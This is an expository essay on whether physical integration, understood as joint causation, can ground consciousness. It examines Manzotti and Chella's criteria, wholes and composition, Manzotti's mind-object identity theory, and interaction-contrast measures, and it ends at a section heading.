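# Physical integration as a basis for consciousness: joint causation, physical grounding and the problem of circularity

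## What integration means and what a causal account of it must achieve

In the study of consciousness, physical integration is the property by which many physical parts form one whole. Interest in it comes from the unity of experience. A person looking at a street has one experience that includes many colours, shapes and sounds, rather than a separate experience of each. Many scientists and philosophers infer that whatever in the brain underlies such an experience must also form one whole. "Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system.

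It is harder to say what the hanging together consists in. In *Physical integration* (2014), the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti and the roboticist Antonio Chella sought an answer that mentions only physical causes. They based it on joint causation, in which several events together produce an effect that none of them produces alone. They also named four criteria that such an account should meet.

### The unity of consciousness

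The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with a driver, Mary, waiting at a red light. She sees protesters crossing the road, feels the steering wheel under her fingers, hears a song on the radio and thinks that it is a good day. There is something it is like for her to have each of these experiences, and also something it is like to have them all at once, which seems to be more than the sum of the individual experiences. Raymont (2005) makes the same observation in *Conscious Unity*, where he describes being aware of a back pain, the characters on a computer screen and the noise of traffic through a single experience.

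Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, distinguish several relations that "unity" can mean. Two experiences have objectual unity if they present the same object, as when someone sees one book as both red and rectangular. Explaining how the brain does this, when it processes colour and shape in different places, is a large part of what psychologists call the binding problem. Spatial unity requires only that things appear in the same space, as the book and a car outside do. Neither relation covers everything in a person's experience, since melancholy has no location and a birdsong does not belong to the same object as a pain in the shoulder. Subject unity holds between all the experiences a person has at one time, but only by definition. Bayne and Chalmers therefore settle on subsumptive unity, in which a single conscious state encompasses all the others.

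They also distinguish access unity from phenomenal unity, a distinction important for physical integration. Two states have access unity when their contents are jointly available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. They have phenomenal unity when there is something it is like to be in both together. The two kinds of unity usually occur together in people, but access unity is a matter of what a system can do with its information, and phenomenal unity does not appear to be.

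Philosophers disagree about how unified experience is. Bayne and Chalmers defend the thesis that all of a subject's conscious states at a time are necessarily unified, though they are not certain of it. Thomas Nagel argued that unity can break down in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and Daniel Dennett argued that much of the apparent unity is an illusion. The search for physical integration can rest on the weaker premise that experience is often unified and that this unity needs explaining.

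Descartes inferred from the unity of the mind that it is not material, because he could find no parts in his own mind and held that everything material has parts. Anyone who thinks the brain produces experience has to reject some step of this argument, and one way is to look for something in the brain that has parts but is still unified. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) also ties consciousness to unity, arguing that if a conscious system consisted of two nearly independent parts, they would feel like two separate conscious beings. He calls it "rather uncontroversial" that integration is necessary for consciousness.

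Still, it can be a mistake to infer one physical process from one experience. An experience of something red does not require red neurons, so an experience of one scene might not require one brain process. Bayne and Chalmers explicitly set aside neurophysiological unity, the involvement of a single brain area or mechanism, as a different subject. Chella and Manzotti (2016), in *The Causal Roots of Integration and the Unity of Consciousness*, treat the compatibility of unity with the physical underpinnings of experience as a problem in itself. The best short argument for the inference is probably an expanded version of Tegmark's. If two halves of a system have no effect on each other, then nothing in one half depends on what happens in the other, and it is hard to see how a single experience could span both. This argument supports some causal connection between the parts, but leaves open how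 much and what kind.

### Four senses of "integration"

Writers on consciousness use "integration" for at least four things, one of which is a property of the contents of experience. Brogaard, Chomanski and Gatzia (2020), in *Consciousness and information integration*, use it this way when they describe how sensory information about shape, colour, motion and place combines into the perception of, say, a blue square moving to the right. Integrated content includes information that the separate features don't provide. A mind that only registered blue and a square in the same place would lack the information that the blue thing is the square thing.

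A second use of "integration" concerns functions. In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, specialised systems for seeing, hearing and moving share their results through a common working memory. Brogaard and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which participants must press a button only when they hear a sharp tone and see a blob with soft edges. If the system cannot use the information from ear and eye together to make the decision, it has not integrated that information in the sense the theory requires.

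Integration can also be a property of physical parts and how they act on one another. Manzotti and Chella use the word in this sense in their title. So does the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi in his integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal power that a system has over itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes the theory as requiring "physical, not merely functional, integration".

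The last sense of integration, as in "integrative neuroscience", refers to a way of doing research rather than a property of brains. *The future of integrative neuroscience* (Buhusi et al., 2023) describes the approach as combining findings about single neurons, circuits and whole brains with methods from chemistry, genetics, molecular biology and other fields. In the *Journal of Integrative Neuroscience*, Manzotti and Chella contrast this methodological integration with integration as a level of physical organisation.

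One kind of integration can occur without another. The printed words "blue square" have integrated content, though the specks of ink don't act on each other. The girders of a bridge hold one another up but represent nothing. A conventional computer could do the tone-and-blob task by fetching one number at a time from memory, so that the information would jointly affect the button press even though few of the machine's parts would interact at any moment. Scientists could produce a unified theory of an organ whose parts work independently.

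Arguments about consciousness often shift from one sense of "integration" to another, and an author who uses the word for both experience and physical systems may not notice the shift. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) classifies integration under the contents of consciousness, along with binding and the sequential order of experiences. Integrated information theory also starts with experience, claiming that it does not reduce to separate elements, and then explicitly postulates that the physical system must be irreducible too.

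### Aggregates, wholes and causes

A digital camera's image sensor holds millions of tiny light detectors called photodiodes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses them as an example of parts that work in causal isolation. Each photodiode sets the value of its own pixel without influencing its neighbours. The sensor is therefore an aggregate, a collection whose effects are only the separate effects of its members. A viewer sees one picture, but inside the camera there are only the pixel values.

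Now suppose that the camera also has a circuit that adds up the current from all the photodiodes and fires the flash when the total falls below a set level. No photodiode can fire the flash merely by going dark itself. The flash is a joint effect, meaning one that depends on several causes acting together, and the photodiodes do form a whole with respect to it. If *x*ᵢ is the light falling on photodiode *i*, then pixel *i* has the value *f*(*x*ᵢ), whereas the flash has the value *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ). Unlike the set of pixel equations, the flash equation cannot be split into separate equations, one for each photodiode.

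To find out which equations hold, one has to set a part to a chosen state and see what changes elsewhere. Observation alone is not enough, because parts can agree without influencing each other. In a photograph of a white wall, neighbouring pixels agree almost perfectly because the same wall lights both. Putting tape over one photodiode ends the agreement and shows that neither pixel was influencing the other. Intervention also shows which variable is the cause. As Ohmura and Kuniyoshi point out, the equations of physics relate earlier and later states, and one can often run them either way, so they do not by themselves identify the cause. But darkening a photodiode changes the pixel, while overwriting the pixel in the camera's memory does not change the photodiode.

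Neuroscientists can do something similar to a living brain. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* describes how they disturb a patch of the cortex with a brief magnetic pulse and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. In waking people, and in people who dream during sleep or under the anaesthetic ketamine, the disturbance spreads widely, lasts long and takes different forms in different places. In deep dreamless sleep, and under other anaesthetics, it stays local and soon dies out. This is evidence that conscious brains have more far-reaching causal connections. But a pulse to one patch does not show which parts of the brain have effects together that they lack separately.

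Interventions test for counterfactual dependence. An effect depends on a cause in this sense if it would not have happened without the cause. In a room only slightly too dark for the camera, a little more light on one corner of the sensor would have prevented the flash, so the flash depended on the darkness of that corner. In a pitch-black room, the flash would have fired even with that extra light, so it did not depend on that corner's darkness. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has more causes than it needs. Overdetermination is a problem for any definition that tests one part at a time, because in the pitch-black room the flash does not depend on the darkness of any single photodiode, even though their combined darkness causes it.

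Networks can be feedforward, with signals passing only one way, or recurrent, with signals that also loop back. The camera's flash circuit is feedforward because signals pass from the photodiodes through the adding circuit to the flash. It would become recurrent if light from the flash reached the photodiodes and the circuit then switched the flash off. *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated Information Theory* (2021) explains that, according to the theory, networks with feedback integrate information and feedforward networks do not. Yet the simple flash circuit produces a joint effect without a loop, so an account based on joint effects will classify some ordinary devices differently from an account based on loops.

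### The four criteria

Manzotti and Chella's four criteria are physical grounding, causal efficacy, no circularity and scaling. These names can be read more or less strictly, and the choice of reading matters a good deal.

**Physical grounding** requires that integration consist in physical facts and not in a way of describing them. An engineer can draw one box around a radio and a toaster and label it a system without changing either appliance. If integration is supposed to explain why there is an experience at all, it must be there whether or not anyone draws the box. The camera's picture fails this test because it is the viewer who makes the pixels one picture. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) later raised a similar objection to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role,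 regardless of what it consists of. They object that a functional description is the same for a system of neurons and a system of electronic switches, and so leaves out the physical constituents.

**Causal efficacy** is the further requirement that being integrated make a difference to what happens. Some physical facts make no such difference; for example, the distance between two photodiodes could double without changing the pixel values. The background is Alexander's dictum, that to be real is to have causal powers. Chella and Manzotti list the dictum and overdetermination among the subjects of their 2016 chapter. Manzotti and Chella make the related argument that physical events can be measured only because they have effects. Theories that identify consciousness with a pattern of causes may fail the requirement less obviously. Barnden (2024), in *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*,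 raises the challenge that the individual causes may be enough to produce the very effects these theories credit to the pattern, which would make the pattern dispensable.

The demand for **no circularity** rules out defining integration through a mind, a subject or an observer and then explaining the mind by integration. Bayne and Chalmers's notion of subject unity illustrates the problem. If experiences are unified because they belong to one subject, and a subject is whatever has unified experiences, nothing has been explained. Circularity can also be much harder to spot. Tim Bayne later analysed unity as membership in one total experience and relied on an intuitive grasp of what a "phenomenal field" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that this grasp is too close to the grasp of unity itself for the analysis to add much. A physical explanation of experience cannot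 survive that complaint, although an analysis in experiential terms can, since it isn't meant to explain experience in non-mental terms.

**Scaling** requires that a definition which works for a few parts also work for very large networks. A definition can fail this requirement by needing too much computation. If applying it means trying every way of cutting a system in two, ten parts need 511 cuts and three hundred need about 10⁹⁰, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons. A definition can also fail because it no longer picks out a definite system. "Every part has some influence on every other" picks out something definite among three logic gates. In a large brain, however, nearly everything has some slight influence on nearly everything else, and so does the surrounding body, so the definition picks out one enormous whole with no boundary. Scaling differs somewhat from the universality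 that Ohmura and Kuniyoshi ask of theories of consciousness, which requires a theory to apply to different kinds of system, including artificial ones, whatever their size.

### Who would reject them

Accepting all four criteria means taking a disputed position. A functionalist will reject physical grounding in its strict form. Functionalists agree that every function needs some physical machinery to carry it out, but they think the role is what matters and that two systems with the same roles deserve the same verdict. They see it as a strength of the theory that neurons and switches can share a description. Peebles (2021), in *Phenomenology and the unity of consciousness*, goes further and analyses the unity of consciousness entirely as access unity. If Peebles is right, there is no additional unity for a physical whole to explain.

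Dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, reject physical grounding outright. Descartes is the obvious example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a recent revival of interest in his argument from unity. Some dualists are also epiphenomenalists, who hold that conscious states have causes but no effects. They can still accept causal efficacy as a requirement on integration in the brain, since they deny only that the experience has effects. They would disagree with Manzotti and Chella, who treat consciousness as part of the physical world, so that if integration has effects, consciousness does too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle behind this, that to exist is to make a difference, plausible but not self-evident.

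Some philosophers also oppose the ban on circularity. They take it as basic that certain experiences belong to one subject, and will say that unity could never be defined without mental terms. Scaling is the least partisan of the four requirements, though a theorist may object that a correct definition need not be easy to compute. This is a fair reply to the complaint that a definition is too difficult to compute, but it doesn't help a definition that counts everything as one whole.

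### Two simple candidates

Perhaps the most natural first guess is that integration is dense wiring, meaning very many connections between a network's parts. This account does well on grounding, because connections between neurons are physical and can be defined without reference to a mind. It also scales, because connections can be counted in a network of any size, although the count does not determine how many are enough or where one whole stops and the next begins. It fails on causal efficacy, because a wire that carries no signal does nothing, and a thousand wires that carry copies of the same signal may do no more than one.

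Tononi (2005), in *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain*, points out that the cerebellum has even more neurons than the cerebral cortex but does not contribute to the contents of consciousness as the cortex does. This is more direct evidence against explaining consciousness by the number of neurons than by the density of their wiring. Sleep is clearer evidence against the wiring explanation. Consciousness fades in dreamless sleep and returns in the morning while the brain's wiring stays very nearly the same, so a change in the number of connections does not explain the difference.

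The second candidate, synchronous firing, repairs this defect because it concerns what neurons do and not merely how they connect. Neurons that fire in step would form a whole. Spike times are physical, and one can record them without mentioning a mind. But someone has to decide how close together two spikes must be to count as simultaneous, and if that choice merely suits the experimenter, grounding is in doubt again. Efficacy is again the harder test, because two neurons can fire together when a third drives both, and their synchrony may then make no difference to anything.

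Tononi also notes that consciousness is much reduced during generalised seizures, when large numbers of neurons across the brain fire together. So synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness. It could still be the right account of integration, because integration might be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient, and a seizing brain might be integrated without being conscious. The objection from the clocks is more fundamental because it concerns integration itself.

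Synchrony between the two neurons makes a causal difference if both send signals to a third neuron that fires only when the signals arrive at the same moment. An experimenter can confirm this by delaying one signal, which silences the third neuron. But the timing matters only because of this receiver. Without it, the same two neurons, firing just as before, are an aggregate again, because their joint effect on the receiver was what made them a whole.

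## Joint causation as the mark of a whole

If two neurons form a whole because they jointly affect a third, the same reasoning should hold outside the brain. Two people who lift a piano that neither could lift alone would form a whole while they lift it, as would the three legs of a stool while they keep it upright. In 2009 Manzotti defended this as a thesis about objects in general. He claimed that to exist is to be the cause of a causal process, and that a whole is the cause of a process with a joint effect. Because processes take time, a whole on this view takes place over an interval, as a concert does, and is never complete at an instant.

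The claim about existence is close to Alexander's dictum, which restates an older idea called the Eleatic principle. In their published conversation *What is “an object” in the end?*, Manzotti and Parks trace this principle to Plato's *Sophist*, where a visitor from Elea proposes that a thing truly exists if it has some capacity to act on something else or be acted on, even slightly and only once. Manzotti's own condition is stricter, because a capacity can go unused. *Mind-Object Identity* (Manzotti, 2019) holds that a property exists only when it has the opportunity to produce effects. Manzotti argues that nobody could observe or act on a thing without effects, so it could not belong to the world people know. That is a better reason to ignore such things than to deny that they exist, as he more or less grants.

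The two claims support each other. If existing means causing, then a whole that is more than its separate parts must cause something its parts do not cause separately, namely a joint effect.

### When parts compose something

Philosophers have long asked when several things make up one further thing. Peter van Inwagen named this the special composition question, and Gamper (2024), in *Causal Principles in Material Constitution*, reviews the main answers. Universalists say that any things compose something, which commits them to the "trout-turkey", an object made of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey. Nihilists say that no two things ever compose anything, so there are no tables or dogs. Van Inwagen says that things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are dogs but no tables. Ned Markosian thinks composition is a brute fact with no general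 rule behind it.

Manzotti's answer is restricted, like van Inwagen's, but it allows for stools and pianos, and it gives a rule for composition, which Markosian's does not. Gamper quotes van Inwagen as concluding that any plausible answer between the two extremes will identify composition with some causal relation, as Manzotti's does. But van Inwagen worried that causal relations such as contact are vague, and that this would make existence itself vague. James van Cleve later discussed a related argument that composition happens always or never. If it happened only sometimes, a series of tiny steps would connect a case where it happens with a case where it doesn't. No single step could make the difference, yet whether something exists must always be definite.

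Where an effect has a threshold, joint causation can explain reasonably well how a tiny change determines whether things form a whole. Suppose a shelf breaks under ten kilograms or more, and it holds a six-kilogram turkey and a four-kilogram trout. Together they break it, though neither would have done so alone. If the trout were one gram lighter, the shelf would hold and there would be no joint effect. This explanation works less well for effects that come in degrees. How far the shelf bends depends on every gram, so even a fly that landed on the turkey would count as part of the whole.

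Gamper prefers a different causal rule, that things compose something when they have a common cause. If all causes go back to the Big Bang, this rule makes everything part of everything, so Gamper narrows it to causes with no intermediate cause between them. The camera sensor from earlier suggests that joint effects are a better criterion than common causes. One white wall can light all the photodiodes and still leave them an aggregate, because they need the flash circuit to produce an effect together.

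The hardest challenge comes from Trenton Merricks, whom Manzotti names among the modern heirs of the Eleatic principle. Merricks used the principle to argue that ordinary objects do not exist. When a baseball breaks a window, he argued, its atoms acting together cause the break. That leaves nothing for the baseball itself to cause, unless the break had two sufficient causes, and an object that causes nothing does not exist. Merricks exempted people because he thought that conscious thought lets them cause things that their atoms do not already account for.

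A defender of joint causation can reply by appealing to the words "acting together". If the baseball just is those atoms in so far as they jointly break the window, it isn't a rival cause. But then the whole is not a further object, and Manzotti wants more than that. He tells Parks that an apple is something more than its atoms, because it exists relative to a human body. This stronger claim brings back Merricks's question about what the extra object does. The weaker claim is enough for an account of physical integration, which needs only a real difference between atoms that act jointly and atoms that don't.

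### From objects to brains

Manzotti and Chella applied this idea to neural networks in 2014. Two years later, Chella and Manzotti asked the wider question of whether the unity of consciousness is compatible with "the fabric of the physical world in general".

It is more useful to ask whether anything physical is ever one thing than to ask only about the brain. If the nihilists are right that nothing physical is, then no process in the brain is one thing either, and any search for a special ingredient that unifies the brain will fail. If joint causes are ordinary, the brain needs no such ingredient. It would still have to be unusual in how many things it brings together, and in which ones, but it would bring them together in the same way that stools and shelves do.

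Manzotti's example is his son's face. The eyes, nose and mouth are separate things, but they produce a joint effect when they are in front of a person with a working fusiform gyrus, a brain region that responds to faces. Manzotti holds that this makes them one composite object, and that without such a region there would be only skin and hair.

The whole in this example is the group of causes. The effect happens in the fusiform gyrus, which isn't part of the face. Similarly, when two neurons in a network make a third one fire, the two senders form the whole. The receiver isn't part of it, just as the broken shelf isn't part of the whole formed by the trout and the turkey. The receiver can be part of another whole if it acts with other neurons on something further along. A layered network would therefore contain many small wholes, each existing because its members act together on a neuron in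 the next layer.

### A reconstruction of the definition

Joint causation can be reconstructed as a set of counterfactual conditions, starting from Manzotti's distinction between a cause and the conditions without which it would not be a cause. When a spark causes a fire, for example, oxygen is a condition. If *C* is the cause, *G* the conditions and *E* the effect, then *C* and *G* together bring about *E*, but neither does so without the other.

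These three statements stay the same if *C* and *G* change places, so they cannot show which of the two is the cause. The difference lies elsewhere: a cause is an event that actually occurs, whereas a condition may be only a state of affairs, like the presence of oxygen in the room. Joint causation is what results when two events stand in the relation that the spark has to the oxygen. On this reconstruction, events *A* and *B* jointly cause *E* under conditions *G* if all of them are actual and the following hold:

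1. With *A*, *B* and *G* in place, *E* occurs.
2. Without *A*, but with *B* and *G*, *E* does not occur.
3. Without *B*, but with *A* and *G*, *E* does not occur.
4. With *G* alone, *E* does not occur.
5. Every part of *E* depends on both *A* and *B*.

An experimenter can check the first four by switching the events on and off. The fourth excludes a device that signals whenever its two inputs agree. Such a device signals when both inputs are on and stops when only one goes off, but it signals again when both are off, so the inputs were hardly producing the signal.

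A very simple neuron shows how the conditions work. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and it fires if *a* + *b* reaches its threshold. The table shows its behaviour at two thresholds and compares it with a pair of neurons, X and Y, that have one input each.

| Input *A* | Input *B* | One neuron, threshold 2 | One neuron, threshold 1 | X driven by *A*, Y driven by *B* |
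|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | fires | fires | X and Y fire |
| on | off | silent | fires | only X fires |
| off | on | silent | fires | only Y fires |
| off | off | silent | silent | both silent |

A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 2 fires when both inputs are on, and removing either one stops it from firing. The inputs are therefore a joint cause, and on Manzotti's account they form a whole.

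X and Y show why the fifth condition is needed. Suppose someone calls "X and Y both firing" a single effect. It occurs when both inputs are on and disappears when either goes off, so it passes the first four tests even though the two inputs have nothing to do with each other. A definition of wholes by their joint effects has a problem if any two effects can count as one just by being mentioned together. Requiring the effect itself to be a whole would start a regress, because it would need a further joint effect to make it one, and that effect would need another. The fifth condition excludes the case without a regress, because X's firing is a part of the supposed effect that depends only on *A*. A spike in the threshold-2 neuron also has parts, the many ions crossing a membrane, but without both inputs there would have been no spike for any of them to belong to.

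At threshold 1 the effect is overdetermined, like the flash in the pitch-black room. The neuron still fires when one input is removed, so conditions 2 and 3 fail and the test detects no joint cause. This seems right, because either input alone is enough. But removing the inputs one at a time also fails to identify any cause, even though the inputs made the neuron fire.

One repair is to describe the effect more exactly. In a real neuron, two inputs may trigger a spike a fraction of a millisecond sooner than one would, so the spike at that exact moment depends on both. But almost anything nearby affects the exact timing of a spike, so this repair would count nearly every influence as a joint cause. Another repair is to consider removing both inputs together. That would silence the neuron, but being able to replace each other would be an odd reason to call two inputs a whole.

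It seems best to use separate tests for causing and for causing jointly. An input is a cause if the effect depends on it for at least one setting of the other input. Both inputs pass this test at threshold 2, where firing depends on each when the other is on, and at threshold 1, where it depends on each when the other is off. They are joint causes only if neither would have been enough alone, which is true at threshold 2 and false at threshold 1. These tests give sensible results for two inputs, but a third makes things harder. At threshold 2 with three inputs on, no single input is necessary or sufficient, and neurons with thousands of inputs are in that position most of the time. Numerical measures of how far causes act together are partly meant to handle such cases.

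### Too many wholes

Joint causes are everywhere, and the usual objection is that a theory that counts every stool and overloaded shelf as a whole has not identified anything special about brains. Manzotti can accept the premise that joint causes are everywhere, because he offers a general account of wholes, which should apply wherever wholes exist.

More awkwardly, the trout-turkey can again qualify as a whole. On the overloaded shelf, every gram is needed for the break, so the front half of the trout and the back half of the turkey are each necessary. If the remaining halves count as background conditions, these two halves satisfy the definition. Requiring a whole to include all the events that the effect depends on would exclude them, because the whole would then be the entire trout and turkey, and the trout-turkey only a piece of it. But an effect can depend on a large number of events.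 A neuron's spike depends on its inputs, and also on the blood that supplied it with oxygen a moment ago and on the heartbeat that moved the blood.

The account relies here on the distinction between causes and conditions, which may not be strong enough. Suppose that input *B* to the threshold-2 neuron stays on all day. *B* now looks like a condition, and *A* looks like the only cause of each spike, yet the current flowing into the cell at the moment of firing is the same as before. If *A* and *B* have stopped being a whole, it is because *B* has been on for so long, and it is hard to say how long would be long enough. If integration is a physical fact, that should not be left to the person describing the neuron. Counting every standing condition as a cause would remove the arbitrariness, but the whole would then include most of the body.

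Wholes also overlap. If neuron *A* acts with *B* on one target and with *C* on another, then *A* and *B* form a whole, and so do *A* and *C*. But *B* and *C* may have no joint effect, and all three together may have none either. Manzotti replies that existence is relative. A car has one velocity relative to the road and another relative to a passing plane, and neither is more real than the other. He thinks one collection of atoms can similarly be several objects at once, each relative to a different thing.

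That is a good answer for cars and apples, but it is less satisfying for experience, where the unity to be explained covers everything a person is aware of at a time. Mary, the driver at the red light, is aware of the protesters, the song and the wheel in one experience. If the protesters and the song jointly affect one group of neurons, and the song and the wheel another, joint causation gives two overlapping wholes instead of one. A single whole requires an event that depends on all three. Manzotti (2016) says in *Experiences are Objects* that the body lets a collection of objects "act together" as one composite "super-object", and that this is what people call the mind. This requires an event in the body that depends on everything in the collection at once. It is far from obvious that brains contain such an event, since someone can be aware of the song without it affecting what they do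 about the protesters.

### Waiting for the effect

If parts form a whole by having a joint effect, whether they form one is not settled until the effect happens. Suppose two neurons have fired and their signals are on the way to a third. The two neurons form a whole if both signals arrive, but not if something blocks one signal a millisecond before arrival, even though the neurons did the same thing in either case. Manzotti denies that this is causation running backwards in time, although it sounds like it. He says an object remains undefined until a process fixes its properties, and that "the flow of time moves only forward".

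He is right that nothing has to travel back in time. A shot fired at noon may become a fatal shot at six, when the victim dies, though nothing at six alters the bullet. But being fatal did not make the shot do more damage. If being a whole is like that, it cannot help bring about the effect, and so it does not meet the demand for causal efficacy, read strictly. A looser reading requires only that joint causation be a matter of what causes what, which it plainly is.

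One could avoid the wait by saying that two neurons form a whole if they *would* jointly fire a third, even if they never do. This is closer to what Plato's visitor proposed. But it gives up Manzotti's insistence on actual effects, and it again multiplies wholes, because endlessly many things would have joint effects in some circumstances. The magnetic-pulse experiments do not decide between the two versions, because a pulse that fades quickly in a sleeping brain shows a change both in what the neurons would do and in what they actually do.

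Manzotti applies his own version even to colour. He imagines a red ruby on a planet many light years away, with nobody there to see it. According to him, the ruby has no colour until someone with normal colour vision looks at it through a telescope, and the redness then takes place on the planet, at the time the light set out. Few readers will accept this as easily as the case of the fatal shot, because anyone would expect whether a shot is fatal to depend on later events, but not whether a ruby is red.

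### From being a whole to being conscious

Even if all these difficulties have answers, the account explains only when things form a whole. Two people carrying a piano jointly cause it to move, but they do not thereby share an experience, and the definition does not explain why there would be something it is like to be a joint cause. However, Manzotti and Chella hold only that understanding consciousness *requires* a causal model of integration, and such a model could be worth having even if it does not fully explain consciousness.

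Even so, something must distinguish the wholes that matter for consciousness from the piano carriers. One could require that the whole be very complex, or that its effects guide behaviour. The first requirement needs an argument for why complexity should give rise to experience, and the second makes the explanation functionalist, which Manzotti and Chella reject. In the work he published alone, Manzotti gave up the idea that a whole in the brain produces an experience, and instead identified the experience with a whole outside the brain.

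In *Mind-Object Identity*, Manzotti considers Jacqueline, who is looking at an apple. He argues that if her experience is physical, it must be a physical thing with the properties she finds in it. She finds something red, round and shiny. Nothing in her brain is red, round or shiny, but the apple is all three, so he concludes that her experience of the apple is the apple. The weak point is the assumption that an experience of red must itself be red. Most philosophers who locate experience in the brain deny this. They say that a brain process can represent redness without being red, as the word "red" does when printed in black. Manzotti answers that words represent things only because people agree on what they mean, and that nobody has ever observed a physical thing being "about" another without such an agreement. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether representation can be explained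 physically.

### What the body does

Damage to the brain plainly changes experience, so if experience is outside the body, the body must still have some role in it. Manzotti describes this role as causal rather than constitutive and compares the body to a dam. The lake would not exist without the dam, but it is made of water, not concrete. He also compares the body to a refrigerator door. The light is on whenever anyone looks, because opening the door switches it on. Similarly, the familiar objects of a person's world are always there for that person because the body that helps to bring them about is always there too.

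Joint causation remains part of this later theory. A chapter by Manzotti (2017), *The actual object*, has a section called "The joint cause", followed soon after by one called "Bodies are object-makers". In terms of the simple neuron, the body takes the place of the receiving cell. It supplies the conditions under which outside events can act together, and it is where their joint effect occurs. The events themselves make up the object, and the object is the experience. On this view, a colour-blind person isn't wrong about the traffic light, because a different body allows a different joint effect and therefore a different object.

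Dreams are the obvious difficulty, since a dreamer can see an apple when there is none. Manzotti replies that the causes of an experience may lie far in the past, as they do when someone looks at a star. In his example, someone sees a pink building, an elephant and a flying bird on different days. A year later, during sleep, the three produce a joint effect in the person's brain. Manzotti regards their combination as a pink flying elephant, a physical object whose parts are scattered over space and time. He says that a hallucination with an elementary ingredient the person had never encountered would refute his theory. He cites reports that people born blind do not dream in colour, which fit his theory but also fit the ordinary view that a visual system needs visual input to develop normally.

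Stronger evidence counts against him. Marvan and Polák (2022), in *Neurocentrist identity theory and neuro-phenomenal typing*, point out that if experiences are external objects, similar experiences should go with physically similar objects, but often they don't. Blue surfaces reflect light much as green ones do and quite unlike purple ones, but people experience blue as closer to purple. Musks smell alike although their molecules differ widely. In each case the similarity of the experiences matches the similarity of the neural responses. Marvan and Polák also cite a pain study in which highly sensitive people and others received the same stimuli and differed only in cortical activity. They add that it isn't clear which external object a pain is supposed to be.

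Manzotti can say that the relevant object is the surface relative to a visual system, not the surface by itself, so its similarities to other objects will follow that system's responses. This makes the theory consistent with the data on colour and smell, but it also means that the brain's response determines which objects resemble which. It is then difficult to name an observation that would favour locating experience in the object rather than in the brain.

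A causal chain runs from the apple through the light and the retina to the cortex, and the joint effect depends on every stage of it. In *Spread Mind and Causal Theories of Content*, Bielecka (2014) objected to an earlier version of Manzotti's theory on the grounds that nothing in a continuous causal network marks out some causes as the causes of one particular experience. Joint causation partly answers this objection, because it can group the red with the round when they act together, but it doesn't determine how far back along the chain the object lies. The activity of two groups of cells in the retina is also a joint cause, and it is inside the body. Manzotti picks the apple because it has the properties that Jacqueline experiences, so his choice depends on the argument about redness and not on the causal definition.

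Bielecka also complained that the theory rules out mistaken experiences, since it identifies every experience with something real. Manzotti described an illusion as an infrequent correlation among physical events. Bielecka replied that cinema audiences see the illusion of movement in a series of still pictures every time, however many films they have watched.

Manzotti (2026) maintains his position in *Oltre il processo* ("Beyond process"), arguing that existence needs no experiential side and that "to appear is to exist". On this view, wholes and experiences are not two things that need connecting. But the view also makes it hard to say why Jacqueline's body matters more than any other receiver. In the conversation with Parks, a thermometer and a human body are equal conditions for bringing an object into existence, and *Experiences are Objects* states that the human body is not special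 in any respect. The warmth relative to a person is then an experience, while the seventy-two degrees relative to the thermometer is presumably not, although each causes an effect in a physical thing. Manzotti rejects panpsychism, the view that experience is everywhere, on the ground that he adds no mental properties to objects. But without such properties, and with bodies and thermometers treated alike, he can distinguish the two cases only by the causal relation, which is the same in both.

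## Measuring how far causes act together

A neuron with three active inputs and a threshold of 2 still fires when any one input is removed, so removing inputs one at a time cannot explain why it fires. A yes-or-no definition also cannot represent two causes acting together only slightly. Three quantities could replace such a definition: the interaction contrast from statistics, synergy from information theory, and a measure of causal strength for single occurrences.

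### The interaction contrast

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the size of an effect, where *a* is 1 if the first cause is present and 0 if it is absent, and *b* does the same for the second cause. The interaction contrast is

*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0).

The contrast is the difference the first cause makes when the second is present, minus the difference it makes when the second is absent. If two lamps each add 100 units of light to a dark room, the contrast is 200 − 100 − 100 + 0 = 0, so their effects simply add. For a neuron with two inputs and a threshold of 2, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither input alone makes it fire.

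Physicists say that causes obey superposition when their joint effect is exactly the sum of their separate effects. The threshold-2 neuron does not obey superposition, and neither do the channels that produce a spike, which respond to voltage in a steeply non-linear way. The neuron is therefore a counterexample to a preprint, *Causation, Information, and Synergy in the Multiscale Brain Hierarchy* (2025), which holds that physical causal chains always obey superposition. If they did, the contrast would be zero for every physical effect and there would be no joint causation to measure.

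Whether causes add can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a neuron fires once a second with neither input, twice with only the first, three times with only the second and six times with both. The contrast is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because the first input doubles the rate and the second triples it, whether or not the other is on. This is a difficulty for physical grounding, because nothing about the neuron makes one scale the right one.

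All-or-nothing effects avoid this problem, since new numbers for "silent" and "fires" only multiply the contrast by a constant. But the measure has another weakness here, because the contrast of an all-or-nothing effect is zero only if at least one input never makes any difference. An OR gate, which is on if at least one input is on, has a contrast of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An exclusive-or gate, which is on if exactly one input is on, has 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Inputs that back each other up therefore score as far from zero as inputs that are both needed. Only the sign differs, and it flips if one counts silence as the effect instead of firing.

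The three-input neuron shows how averaging can hide an interaction. When its third input is off, the other two work like an AND gate, with a contrast of 1. When the third is on, they work like an OR gate, with a contrast of −1. If the third input is on half the time, the average contrast is zero, as it is for the lamps. Only a further contrast, which compares all eight combinations of the three inputs, shows that their effects don't simply add.

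### Synergy in partial information decomposition

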